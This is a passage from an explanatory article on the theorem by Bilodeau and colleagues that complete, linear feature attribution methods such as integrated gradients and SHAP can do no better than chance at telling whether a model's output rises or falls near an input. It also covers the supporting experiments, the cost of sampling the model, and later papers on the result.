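The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside this range, as a black image or a training set normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it, as the class of ReLU networks is. The method must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that it gives separate scores to effects that do not interact. Integrated gradients and SHAP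 have both properties.

The theorem concerns two rates of correct answers, the person's rate for the rising model they judge least accurately and their rate for the falling model they judge least accurately. These rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the scores already gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

The proof builds a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. With one feature at x = 0.5 and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the score at f(0.5) - f(0). Let f(x) = x between 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the function below 0.4 can give f(0) any value without affecting this range. If f(0) is 1, the score is -0.5 although the output is rising at the input. If f(0) is 0, the score is 0.5. The same construction works for a falling function, so we cannot tell from the score whether the output rises or falls near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many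 features, because when a function depends only on feature j, that feature must get the same score as if it were the only one.

| Score | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes |
| Interventional Shapley values | Yes |
| Conditional Shapley values | No, because they can credit a correlated feature that has no effect of its own |
| Occlusion | Not formally, because the scores need not add up, but the same construction defeats it |
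| Gradient | No, because it does not depend on a baseline or add up to a difference in output |
| Sobol indices and Shapley effects | No, because they describe variance over a distribution and not one prediction |

A score the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable. Conditional Shapley values cannot distinguish f from g, and Sobol indices have no sign. The gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but how small the change must be depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a single distance works for a whole class of models, which is true only if there is a limit on how quickly the models' slopes can change. Without that limit, a function could be flat very close to x and steep just beyond, and it would have the same gradient at x as a constant function.

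Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the simple functions a xⁿ - x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range, to test whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The experiments support local scores only for fairly simple models.

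Running the model repeatedly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, works well for one feature but takes many more runs for several. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and someone wants to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. When ten features are changed together, the same success rate requires roughly 20,000 trials.

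Later papers have mostly refined the result rather than disputed it. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise it as a proof that no method can have both completeness and linearity, but integrated gradients has both. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to give similar scores, so switching between them does little to avoid the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines when an explanation narrows down a model's behaviour more than the prediction alone does. The gradient does not do so for functions made of flat steps, because it is zero on every step regardless of the step's height.

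*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit, which affects even very simple functions if they have one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. This works well for the two thermometers. Setting both to zero at (0.4, 0.4) lowers the output from 0.8 to 0 in both f and g, and the tank can produce zero readings on both. But someone must first decide which inputs belong together, and the group's score cannot show what happens when only one thermometer breaks.
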